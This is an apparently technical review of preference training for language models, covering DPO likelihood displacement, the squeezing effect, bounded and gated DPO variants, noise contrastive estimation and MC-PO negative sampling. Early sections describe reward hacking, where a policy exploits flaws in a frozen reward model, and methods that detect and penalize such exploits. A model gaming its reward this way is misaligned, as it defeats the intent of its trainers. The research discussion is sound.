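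These results provide little evidence about whether fresh negative samples cure spurious modes, because the negative samples here contain no new responses. They are useful as a control. If smoothing the scores on old responses can delay reward hacking, then a delay after retraining on new responses is weak evidence that the new responses caused it. Wolf and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it held the amount of data fixed and changed only its source.

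### Correction during training

A reward model retrained in rounds stays frozen between them, and some recent methods shorten that interval. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning, on groups of responses from the current policy. This is close to the alternating updates in the game between energy and sampler. But the method is self-supervised, so the training signal comes from the models themselves and not from new human judgments. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of response, it is hard to see what would correct the error.

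*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model frozen and corrects the total reward. A separate language model reads the responses that training is currently reinforcing and describes any new exploit as a rule. A judge checks later responses against the active rules, and violations reduce the reward. In EBM terms, each rule adds a term that raises the energy of one region without changing it elsewhere. The method can only penalize exploits that the language model recognizes.

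A reward function corrected along one policy's training path may still be wrong elsewhere. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) examines this in simulated control tasks, using feedback to learn a correction to a faulty reward function. New policies trained from scratch on the repaired reward mostly did well. Training them for longer than the repair had taken improved results in a pandemic simulation, but much longer training made the policy worse again in a glucose-monitoring task. The paper recommends training a new policy for as many steps as the repair took.

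## Probability that moves to responses nobody compared

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its comparisons leave similar gaps. Each pair constrains only the ratio of its two responses' probabilities. Training can therefore succeed on every pair while both responses become less likely and probability moves to a third response that no judge read.

### Two policies with the same loss

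Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D, and the data contain a single comparison, in which A beat B. With β = 1, the following two policies have the same DPO loss.

| | A | B | C | D | Odds of A to B | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.693 |
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.045 | 0.237 | 0.118 | 13.3 | 0.095 |
| Second policy | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.857 | 0.10 | 13.3 | 0.095 |

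The first policy multiplies the reference probability of A by 1.5 and that of B by 0.15. The second multiplies them by 0.1 and 0.01. Both policies increase the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of ten, so both have a loss of −log σ(log 10) = log 1.1, or about 0.095. But the second policy rarely produces A, the preferred answer, and produces C six times in seven.

The KL penalty in RLHF averages over everything the policy produces, so it differs between these two policies, at 0.22 for the first and 1.14 for the second. DPO drops that average. Its derivation guarantees only that the trained policy is optimal for some reward function. The second policy is optimal for one that rates C 3.8 points above A, and a single comparison of A with B cannot rule that function out. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out the reverse problem, that the loss would contain no explicit gradient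 toward C if C were an excellent answer.

Xu and colleagues gave an early warning in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. In small illustrative experiments, the chosen and rejected responses lost probability together, and DPO came to favor responses outside the data. They blamed the absence of sampling during training. Cho, Oh and colleagues reply in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that the loss is also at fault, because such a policy is one of its solutions. The two explanations are compatible. A method that samples from the policy would soon draw C and could penalize it, while a loss that depended on the absolute probability of A would rule out the second policy without any sampling.

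However, a loss that permits a bad policy does not necessarily lead training to it. If the model stored four independent scores and turned them into probabilities with a softmax, each DPO step would raise the score of A, lower that of B by the same amount and leave C and D alone. By the time the ratio of A's probability to B's had grown tenfold, the four probabilities would be about 0.76, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.06. The preferred answer always gains probability in such a model. It can lose probability only if a step on A and B also changes the scores of other responses, which happens in a neural network.

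### Experiments with one prompt and one token

By 2024, researchers had noticed that the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO. Their explanations included limited model capacity, long responses, the number of training examples and the supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on example answers) that usually comes first. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They tested it in a setting where most of these explanations don't apply. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one preferred and one rejected token.

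The preferred token lost probability in every setting. The table shows its probability before training and at the largest drop, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
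| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the drop does not reliably indicate the harm. Llama-3-8B lost almost all its probability for "Yes" in the third pair of rows, but the tokens that gained were "yes" in lower case or after a space, which give the same answer. Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. They call it catastrophic when the probability moves to a much worse response, as when training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" makes it say "Yes". Catastrophic displacement appeared where the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Skipping the supervised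 fine-tuning gave similar results, as did replacing DPO with IPO, a variant whose loss has a finite target for the gap.

### How similar answers drag each other down

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The network represents the text so far as a vector h, the hidden embedding, and stores a vector W_z, the token unembedding, for every token z in the vocabulary. The score of z is the inner product of W_z and h. When training raises the score of a preferred token y⁺ relative to a rejected token y⁻, it moves h in the direction W_y⁺ − W_y⁻. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-probability of any third token z then changes in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_y⁺ − W_y⁻⟩, apart from a constant that is the same for all such tokens.

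If y⁺ and y⁻ mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one vector from the other removes most of that meaning. Take "No" = (2, 1), "Never" = (2, 2) and "Yes" = (−2, 0), where the first coordinate stands for denial and the second for emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1), which has no denial component. Its inner products with the three vectors are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 0 for "Yes", so "Yes" gains the most. Suppose the model starts at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Never", and that only h changes. Moving h three units in that direction multiplies the odds of "No" against "Never" by twenty, which is the kind of change training on the pair is meant to produce, but it also lowers "No" to 0.30 and raises "Yes" to 0.70.

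In a real model the unembeddings change as well, which helps the preferred token. A more general condition covers every parameter. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out the effect of one small DPO step, and in terms of log-probabilities the changes are proportional to

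‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ for the chosen response, and

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖² for the rejected one.

The gap grows by ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability whenever ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ exceeds ‖g_w‖². This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer, and the rejected response then loses probability too.

Computing these gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

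CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨Σ_k h(x, y⁺_{<k}), Σ_k′ h(x, y⁻_{<k′})⟩ − ‖Σ_k h(x, y⁺_{<k})‖².

Here h(x, y_{<k}) is the hidden embedding after the prompt x and the first k − 1 tokens of y. The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, but with sums of hidden embeddings in place of g_w and g_l. Its sign is also reversed, so a high score is a warning. If the embeddings of the preferred response sum to (3, 0) and those of the rejected response to (4, 1), the score is 12 − 9 = 3. If the rejected sum is (1, 4), the score is 3 − 9 = −6. The exact theory gives each inner product its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one because most were positive in the models and data they examined.

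The simplification worked well in tests. For two standard preference data sets, they ranked all pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each group. On the UltraFeedback data, training on a higher-scoring group always lowered the preferred responses' log-probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Neither edit distance, which an earlier paper had proposed as a warning sign, nor the similarity of the last hidden embeddings alone predicted the fall.

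CHES is biased toward pairs whose rejected response is longer. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the sum. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues therefore divide the first term by the product of the two responses' lengths and the second by the square of the preferred response's length.

### A model that learned to stop refusing

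Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both responses got the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

Training was meant to raise refusal rates but lowered them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because the training did not reward it.

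The models already refused often, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals. Preferring one refusal to another is like preferring "No" to "Never". It doesn't indicate whether the model should refuse, and the update can lower the probability of what the two responses share. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training on either kind alone also lowered the refusal rate.

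Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting point. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement.

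These results are striking, but they cover a narrow case. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. They did not test whether CHES filtering helps in such training. Discarding 95 percent of the data would also do more harm where the pairs cover many different skills.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyzes the same fall through the softmax. A gradient descent step of size η that pushes down a rejected token i lowers its score by η · (1 − p_i) and raises the score of every other token j by η · p_j, where p_i and p_j are the tokens' probabilities before the step. Probable tokens therefore get a large boost, while the scores of improbable ones barely change. The table shows one step of size 1 on four tokens.

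| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down the fourth | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down the first | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

The second and third tokens lose more than half their probability when training pushes down the fourth, although neither appears in the training example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax model with one output, they prove that the rejected output loses probability and that the most probable of the others gains. They also report that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected output was initially less likely. Pushing down a probable output instead spreads its probability across the other outputs, which is one reason to prefer rejected responses from the current policy.

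DPO pairs every downward push with an upward one. Where the two responses share all the preceding text, these pushes have opposite effects on all other tokens, and the effects cancel. After the responses diverge, the preceding text differs, so nothing directly offsets the downward push along the rest of the rejected response. Because the model uses the same parameters for all texts, that push also affects other texts.

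Ren and Sutherland tracked several kinds of responses during DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters to find where the probability went. The chosen responses, the rejected ones and paraphrases of both all became less likely. They also recorded the log-probability of the most likely token under the current model at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses rose during supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the distributions became more peaked, but it does not identify a particular response that gained probability, because the tokens come from separate positions and need not form a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the peaks reinforce the model's earlier tendencies and may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

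If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeeze, making them more likely before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses first. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly more often than it won against a model fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four epochs of identical DPO training, the model fine-tuned on both won 69 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 percent with Claude. Its other responses also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

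Squeezing can only be part of the explanation. In the single-token experiments, the preferred token usually began as the most likely one, so squeezing should have raised its probability, but its probability fell. The geometry of the embeddings must account for that drop. Squeezing does explain why probability tends to concentrate on a few outputs after training on long responses that are improbable under the model.

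A theorem by Jian and colleagues states that if a DPO step lowers the probability of the chosen response, the rejected response does not become more likely, and the lost probability goes mainly to y*, the most likely output. The claim about the rejected response follows from the gradient formulas above. The claim about y* needs more than the stated condition, which involves only g_w and g_l, because the change in y*'s probability depends on how its gradient aligns with g_w − g_l. It is safer to treat this second claim as a tendency.

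Their experiment provides evidence of the tendency in a milder case. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with half a billion parameters and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The model's most likely answer was not among the ten. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the model's most likely answer also gained. So probability can move to an uncompared response even when the chosen responses gain probability too, although one arithmetic problem on one small model is little evidence of how often this happens.

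### How much probability leaves the compared responses

Cho and colleagues tracked the total probability of the chosen and rejected responses while training a half-billion-parameter model. The total declined steadily under DPO, and they infer that responses unlike those in the data gained probability. They trained for 100 epochs on one percent of a data set to make the dynamics visible, so the size of the effect may differ in normal training.

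The total probability of uncompared responses is also less informative than it sounds, because they hold almost all the probability before DPO begins. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, a chosen response had an average log-probability of about −90 even after supervised fine-tuning, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10^−39. If the chosen and rejected responses become even less likely, the total barely changes. The drop matters if similar responses become less likely too, and measuring that requires tracking responses outside the pair.

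Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how training changed the probability of responses outside the compared pairs. On a 410-million-parameter model, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.9 on average and that of rejected responses by 26.4. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 27.6, more than that of the rejected responses DPO was supposed to push down, while that of the most likely tokens rose by 5.9. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.5, so the training succeeded by that measure.

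The effect varies a great deal, even between models of the same size. With the same data, chosen responses fell by 6.2 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters but by only 0.06 in a LLaMA model of the same size. On a second data set, the LLaMA model's chosen responses rose by 1.1.

This variation also counts against the claim that the fall is inevitable. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes that claim to Rafailov and colleagues, who derived it from a KL divergence. If the chosen responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's outputs, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over them equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive. Any change to the policy then lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The argument helps explain why longer supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses makes the later fall worse, since the fine-tuning brings the reference model closer to the distribution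 of those responses. But real chosen responses only approximate the reference model's distribution, and a policy can still raise the probability of the particular responses in a finite training set.

### Is this a spurious mode?

Catastrophic displacement fits the definition of a spurious mode, because the model gives high probability to an output that the preference data do not support. In the example, "Yes" is a spurious mode when "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one. Benign displacement does not fit the definition, because lowercase "yes" is no worse than "Yes".

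In both fields, part of the cause is that training has no negative samples for some outputs, so nothing pushes their probability down when it is too high. Contrastive divergence's short chains never reach distant regions, and DPO uses only the responses in its fixed list of pairs.

Probability ends up on uncompared responses for different reasons in EBMs and language models. In the three-state EBM, state C held half the probability from the start and training failed to remove it, whereas in the single-token experiments the preferred answer held most of the probability and training moved it away. Normalization also works differently in the two cases. When an EBM raises the energy of one output and leaves the other energies unchanged, every other output's probability grows by the same factor. In a language model, the softmax is part of the gradient, so a downward push can raise the scores of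 likely tokens more than those of unlikely ones. Neural EBMs also share parameters among outputs and could suffer from the geometric effect. The problem particular to DPO is that a step on two similar responses can cancel the features that made both of them good.

Likelihood displacement is thus a spurious mode that training helps create but can't correct, because it lacks the necessary negative samples. Experience with EBMs suggests drawing fresh negative samples, and the refusal experiment shows that drawing them once is not enough. The pairs in that experiment came from the initial model and stayed fixed as the model changed. Once the model began to comply, new pairs would have included refusals next to compliant answers, and the judge would have preferred the refusals. Razin and colleagues did not try drawing new pairs during training.

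### Supervised terms, bounded losses and gates

The most direct remedy adds a supervised term, α · (−log π_θ(y_w|x)), to the DPO loss. In the four-response example with α = 1, the loss becomes 0.61 for the first policy and 3.31 for the second. Like all next-token training, the supervised term pushes down every token except the correct one at each position of the chosen response, including the uncompared tokens that DPO does not push down.

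The weight α is hard to choose. The DPO term scales its push on the chosen response by at most β, and by less as the gap grows, while the supervised term always scales its push by α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised push is at least ten times as strong. In Cho and colleagues' 100-epoch run, the supervised term drove the probability of chosen responses toward 100 percent and moved the policy far from the reference model. With a small α, the loss behaved much like ordinary DPO.

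DPO-Positive, another variant, adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty prevents most of this drop but does nothing to raise the response's probability above the reference level. In Cho and colleagues' toy test, which had four prompts with four responses each, some uncompared responses still became more likely under DPO-Positive.

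Cho and colleagues' own proposal, Bounded-DPO, changes how the loss treats the rejected response. It replaces π_θ(y_l|x) with the mixture

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π_θ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x).

The mixture's probability for the rejected response cannot fall below (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x), so lowering that response soon has little effect on the loss, and any further improvement has to come from raising the chosen one. With λ = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.32 for the first policy and 1.80 for the second. Training starts from the reference model, whose loss is 0.69, so a run that lowers the loss at every step can never reach the second policy. For a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the chosen response keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its original probability. With many pairs, a lower loss on some can outweigh a higher loss on others, so the guarantee no longer applies to each pair.

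On a benchmark of verifiable instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 25.3 with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 74.3 and 72.7. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small are weak evidence that the healthier dynamics produce a better model.

Gradient-gated DPO weakens the downward push when the rejected response has become improbable. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's log ratio by a gate

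g = σ(50 · (s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the response's tokens. At s = 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At s = 0.1 it is 0.5, and at s = 0.05 only 0.08. Because the gated gap grows more slowly, the loss also takes longer to flatten out, which prolongs the upward push on the chosen response. Bounded-DPO has a similar effect, but its push weakens as the rejected response falls relative to the reference model, so a response that was improbable from the start still gets the full initial push.

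The table compares remedies on the 410-million-parameter model. All figures are changes in log-probability. Cal-DPO ties the implicit rewards to fixed target values, and DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs.

| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Supervised training on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
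| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy protected unrelated responses somewhat but did not help the chosen ones in these tests. The gate did best for both kinds of response, although Cal-DPO came close by fixing the absolute level of the rewards. With the gate, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and data set that Mouiche and Bahi tried. The evidence on answer quality is weaker, because judge models preferred the gated versions in 52 to 69 percent of comparisons but on only 30 prompts, where chance alone can easily move a rate by ten points.

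*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar weight to a 72-billion-parameter model that describes images and answers questions about them. With this method, the model scored 74.6 on a test of college-level questions, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 71.8 for supervised fine-tuning alone. The method also adds a modified supervised stage and takes most of its rejected responses from the current policy, so the comparison with plain DPO does not isolate the effect of the weight.

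### What the downward push contributes

Weakening negative updates does not always help. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues object that squeezing describes the effect of a single negative step, whereas DPO takes thousands of steps that combine negative and positive updates. To separate the effects of the two over a whole run, they had the final model answer new prompts. They then used gradients at earlier checkpoints to measure whether the positive and negative parts of each update made those answers more or less likely.

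For prompts like those in the training data, the positive part accounted for most of the movement toward the final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect in that direction. If squeezing largely determined what a model ends up saying, the negative part should have clearly moved the model toward those answers. For related prompts from a different data set, the positive part contributed more at first while the negative part opposed it, but the negative part contributed more later in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative updates may help DPO generalize to new prompts.

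The measurement alone cannot establish this, because the final answers are whatever the trained model produces, good or bad. In a second, more persuasive experiment, removing the negative part early in training, when it opposed the final answers, lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the positive part late in training. The opposing part evidently helps by restraining the model's movement toward its final answers.

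Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted the weight from positive to negative updates during training, which improved win rates over ordinary DPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters. This schedule is compatible with gradient gating, which reduces negative updates as rejected responses become improbable. Gating tends to reduce these updates late in training, but it depends on the probability of each response rather than on time, so both methods allow a strong late update against a rejected response that is still fairly probable.

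## Choosing which responses to push down

Gates and schedules change how strongly training pushes down a rejected response. A developer can also choose which responses to push down. Work on noise contrastive estimation (NCE) is relevant to this choice because the quality of an NCE model depends heavily on the source of its noise samples. Several groups have applied lessons from this work to preference data.

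### When noise is too easy to recognize

NCE has a binary version as well as a ranking one. In the binary version, the model is given one item at a time and estimates the odds r_θ(y) that it comes from the data rather than the noise. When data and noise items are equally common, the correct odds are p_data(y)/p_n(y). Since the trainer knows p_n, a model that learns these odds has also learned the data distribution.

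However, a model can classify well without estimating the odds accurately. A data item's influence on the training update is proportional to 1/(1 + r_θ(y)), the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. Once the estimated odds reach 1,000 to one, this probability is about 0.001. If the true odds are a billion to one, the estimate is still too low by a factor of a million, but correcting it would barely improve classification.

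In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call a large gap between data and noise a density chasm. In their simplest example, the data and noise follow normal distributions with the same center, but the data have a standard deviation of one millionth and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The model's single parameter sets the width of the peak. Even with 10,000 samples of each kind, the estimate was far off. The model can represent the right answer, and a grid search finds the best value for the samples, so neither the model nor the optimizer can explain the error.

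There is about a 4 percent chance that any of the 10,000 noise samples lands within five standard deviations of the data's center. The nearest one is typically about a hundred standard deviations away, so a model whose peak is several times too wide still separates the data from the noise almost perfectly. In this example, the error fell only linearly as the number of noise samples grew exponentially.

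Rhodes and colleagues found that estimation usually worked when the KL divergence from data to noise was below about 20, and was often badly inaccurate above that. At a divergence of 20, a typical data item is e^20, or about 485 million, times as probable under the data distribution as under the noise. The threshold of 20 is only a rough guide, because the divergence in the example above is just 13.3.

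Their remedy splits one easy classification into several hard ones. They blend data with noise in increasing proportions to create intermediate data sets, train a classifier on each neighboring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

p_0/p_m = (p_0/p_1) · (p_1/p_2) · … · (p_{m−1}/p_m).

Here p_0 is the data distribution and p_m is the noise distribution. In the one-parameter example, this chain gave a better estimate with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. The table shows results in bits per pixel (lower is better) for images of handwritten digits. The copula is a Gaussian model with more flexible distributions for the individual pixels, and the flow is a neural network that turns random numbers into images.

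| Noise distribution | Noise alone | Ordinary NCE | Chain of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Neural flow | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

With Gaussian noise, ordinary NCE learned almost nothing beyond what the noise distribution already captured. With copula noise, the trained model was worse than the noise distribution. NCE produced a good model only when the noise distribution was already nearly as good.

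### A flat loss, even with unlimited data

In the peaked example, having too few samples was enough to cause the failure. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, show that gradient descent can also fail with unlimited data. Their data and noise come from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance R apart. Training starts with the model equal to the noise, where the loss is log 2, as it is at the start of DPO. The lowest possible loss is within a factor of two of exp(−R²/8), which is roughly 0.14 for R = 4 and 0.000004 for R = 10.

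The loss is also extremely flat near its minimum. For R = 10, an error of 0.5 in the parameters raises the loss by no more than about 0.00001. Liu and colleagues prove that to reach the right parameters, gradient descent has to cross a ring where the gradient is about as small as the minimum loss. With ordinary step sizes, the number of steps this takes grows exponentially with R². Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to choose its steps, does no better with its standard step sizes.

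Dividing each gradient by its length solves the problem in this example, because the gradient's direction still gives useful information when its size doesn't. The number of steps required then grows only polynomially with R. Liu and colleagues also replace the logarithmic loss with an exponential one, which lets them prove a similar guarantee for a wide class of distributions. In experiments with a fixed number of updates, normalized gradients did better than ordinary ones on normal distributions and handwritten digits. However, the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart.

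The loss can also flatten when the two distributions have the same mean. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this with ten-dimensional normal distributions whose widths increasingly differ.

Another remedy, from *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (2024), scales up the noise in the loss by a factor ν without drawing more noise samples. A data item's pull then becomes ν/(r_θ(y) + ν). When the estimated odds r_θ(y) are a million to one, the pull is about one millionth for ν = 1 but one half for ν = 1,000,000. Under mild conditions, the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood as ν grows. The scaling strengthens a gradient that has become too small, but it doesn't add noise samples in regions that have none.

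Preference training shares only some of these difficulties. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a uniformly small gradient need not stall training. But pairs that the model already separates still contribute little to the update compared with the others in the batch, and no optimizer can teach the model a distinction that is missing from the comparisons.

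Suppose the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fluency and correctness, and both weights start at zero. The chosen response scores 3 on fluency and 1 on correctness, and the rejected response is gibberish that scores 0 on both. Each training step raises the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. When the gap in implicit reward reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and a step on this pair changes them a 75th as much as the first step did. But a fluent wrong answer, which scores 3 and 0, has an implicit reward just 0.5 below the correct answer's, so the model gives the correct answer only a 62 percent chance of being preferred over the wrong one. If the rejected response had been the fluent wrong answer, training would have changed only the weight on correctness.

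### The MC-PO kernel

Chen and colleagues, whose derivation of DPO from ranking NCE appeared earlier, turned this idea into a training method called Monte-Carlo-based preference optimization (MC-PO). The paper was released as a preprint in 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026. MC-PO chooses each rejected response according to the current policy. Its four-line sampling rule, or kernel, takes a prompt x and its chosen response y_0.

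1. Draw M candidate responses y_1, …, y_M from a proposal distribution μ.
2. Compute a weight for every response, including y_0, as w_i = exp(s(y_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(y_j)), where s is the implicit reward under the current policy.
3. Draw an index z at random with probabilities w_0, …, w_M.
4. Return y_z as the negative sample.

The weights correct for drawing candidates from μ instead of from the model that DPO fits, p_θ = μ · exp(s)/Z, so each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(s). The approximation improves with more candidates. Including y_0 corresponds to starting a chain at the data, as contrastive divergence does. If the kernel returns y_0, the positive and negative terms cancel. In the experiments, the candidates are responses already in the data set, so the kernel only has to score them. Chen and colleagues run the kernel for a single step.

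Two properties of the kernel affect how to read the results. First, its weights depend on how much the policy has raised a response's probability relative to the reference model, not just on the probability itself. Every implicit reward is zero at the start of training, so sampling is uniform. Second, sampling moves away from uniform slowly because Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01, which means one candidate becomes twice as likely as another only when their log ratios differ by 69.

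MC-PO also counts hardness twice, once when it selects a rejected response and again in the DPO loss. For example, if the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0 and two rejected candidates have rewards of 0 and log 4, a contrastive loss that includes all three responses pushes the second candidate down four times as hard as the first. MC-PO selects the second candidate four times as often, and the DPO loss then weights its pair by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the first. The average push on the second candidate is therefore 6.4 times that on the first. With random selection, the ratio is 1.6. So MC-PO overshoots the update derived from its own theory, though on a ratio scale it comes closer than random selection does.

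### Results against DPO

In the two set-ups described earlier, Chen and colleagues trained two models on Nectar, the data set of ranked responses from various language models, and a third, which already had extensive instruction training, on its own responses. For DPO, the researchers picked the rejected responses at random from the same candidates. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4 that each trained model won, according to a judge model, with the standard deviation over three runs.

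| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

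MC-PO beat DPO in all six comparisons and scored highest of the eleven methods in five of them. The largest gain, 10.7 points on Mistral, is the least certain because DPO's three runs there varied so much. Part of MC-PO's advantage may be that it avoids bad runs. The smaller gains on the instruction-trained model fit Chen and colleagues' explanation that its candidates all came from one model and were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

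Chen and colleagues tested the simplest explanation for MC-PO's advantage, that it has access to more rejected responses. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with every chosen response paired with each of its rejected ones. This quadrupled the training time but gave win rates of 34.2 and 59.6 percent, below MC-PO on both benchmarks, which rules out that explanation. According to the preprint, MC-PO takes about 30 percent longer to train than DPO because the policy has to score the candidates.

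Chen and colleagues also compared three ways of using the weights. The kernel draws candidates in proportion to their weights, while the "Max" and "Min" variants always take the one with the highest or lowest weight. Proportional sampling worked best overall, but Max did equally well when each prompt had five good candidates. Min gave low and erratic scores. Proportional sampling and Max both got worse as the better rejected responses were removed from the data, and with only one candidate left, all three methods are the same.

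The online version, OnMC-PO, refreshes the responses during training. On the instruction-trained model, it reached 72.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2 and 77.7 percent on Arena-Hard. Online DPO with randomly chosen rejected responses matched it on AlpacaEval 2 but reached only 73.3 percent on Arena-Hard. The choice of rejected response therefore made a difference only on Arena-Hard, and most of the improvement over the offline methods on AlpacaEval 2 must come from the fresh responses.

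### Near-copies as negatives

Chen and colleagues tested whether harder negatives are always better, which would make a near copy of the chosen response the best rejected response. They swapped two tokens in each chosen response and added the result to the rejected candidates. The table shows win rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Choice of rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, always the near-copy | 1.1 | 3.2 |
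| DPO, random candidate | 23.6 | 50.5 |
| MC-PO | 29.0 | 58.1 |

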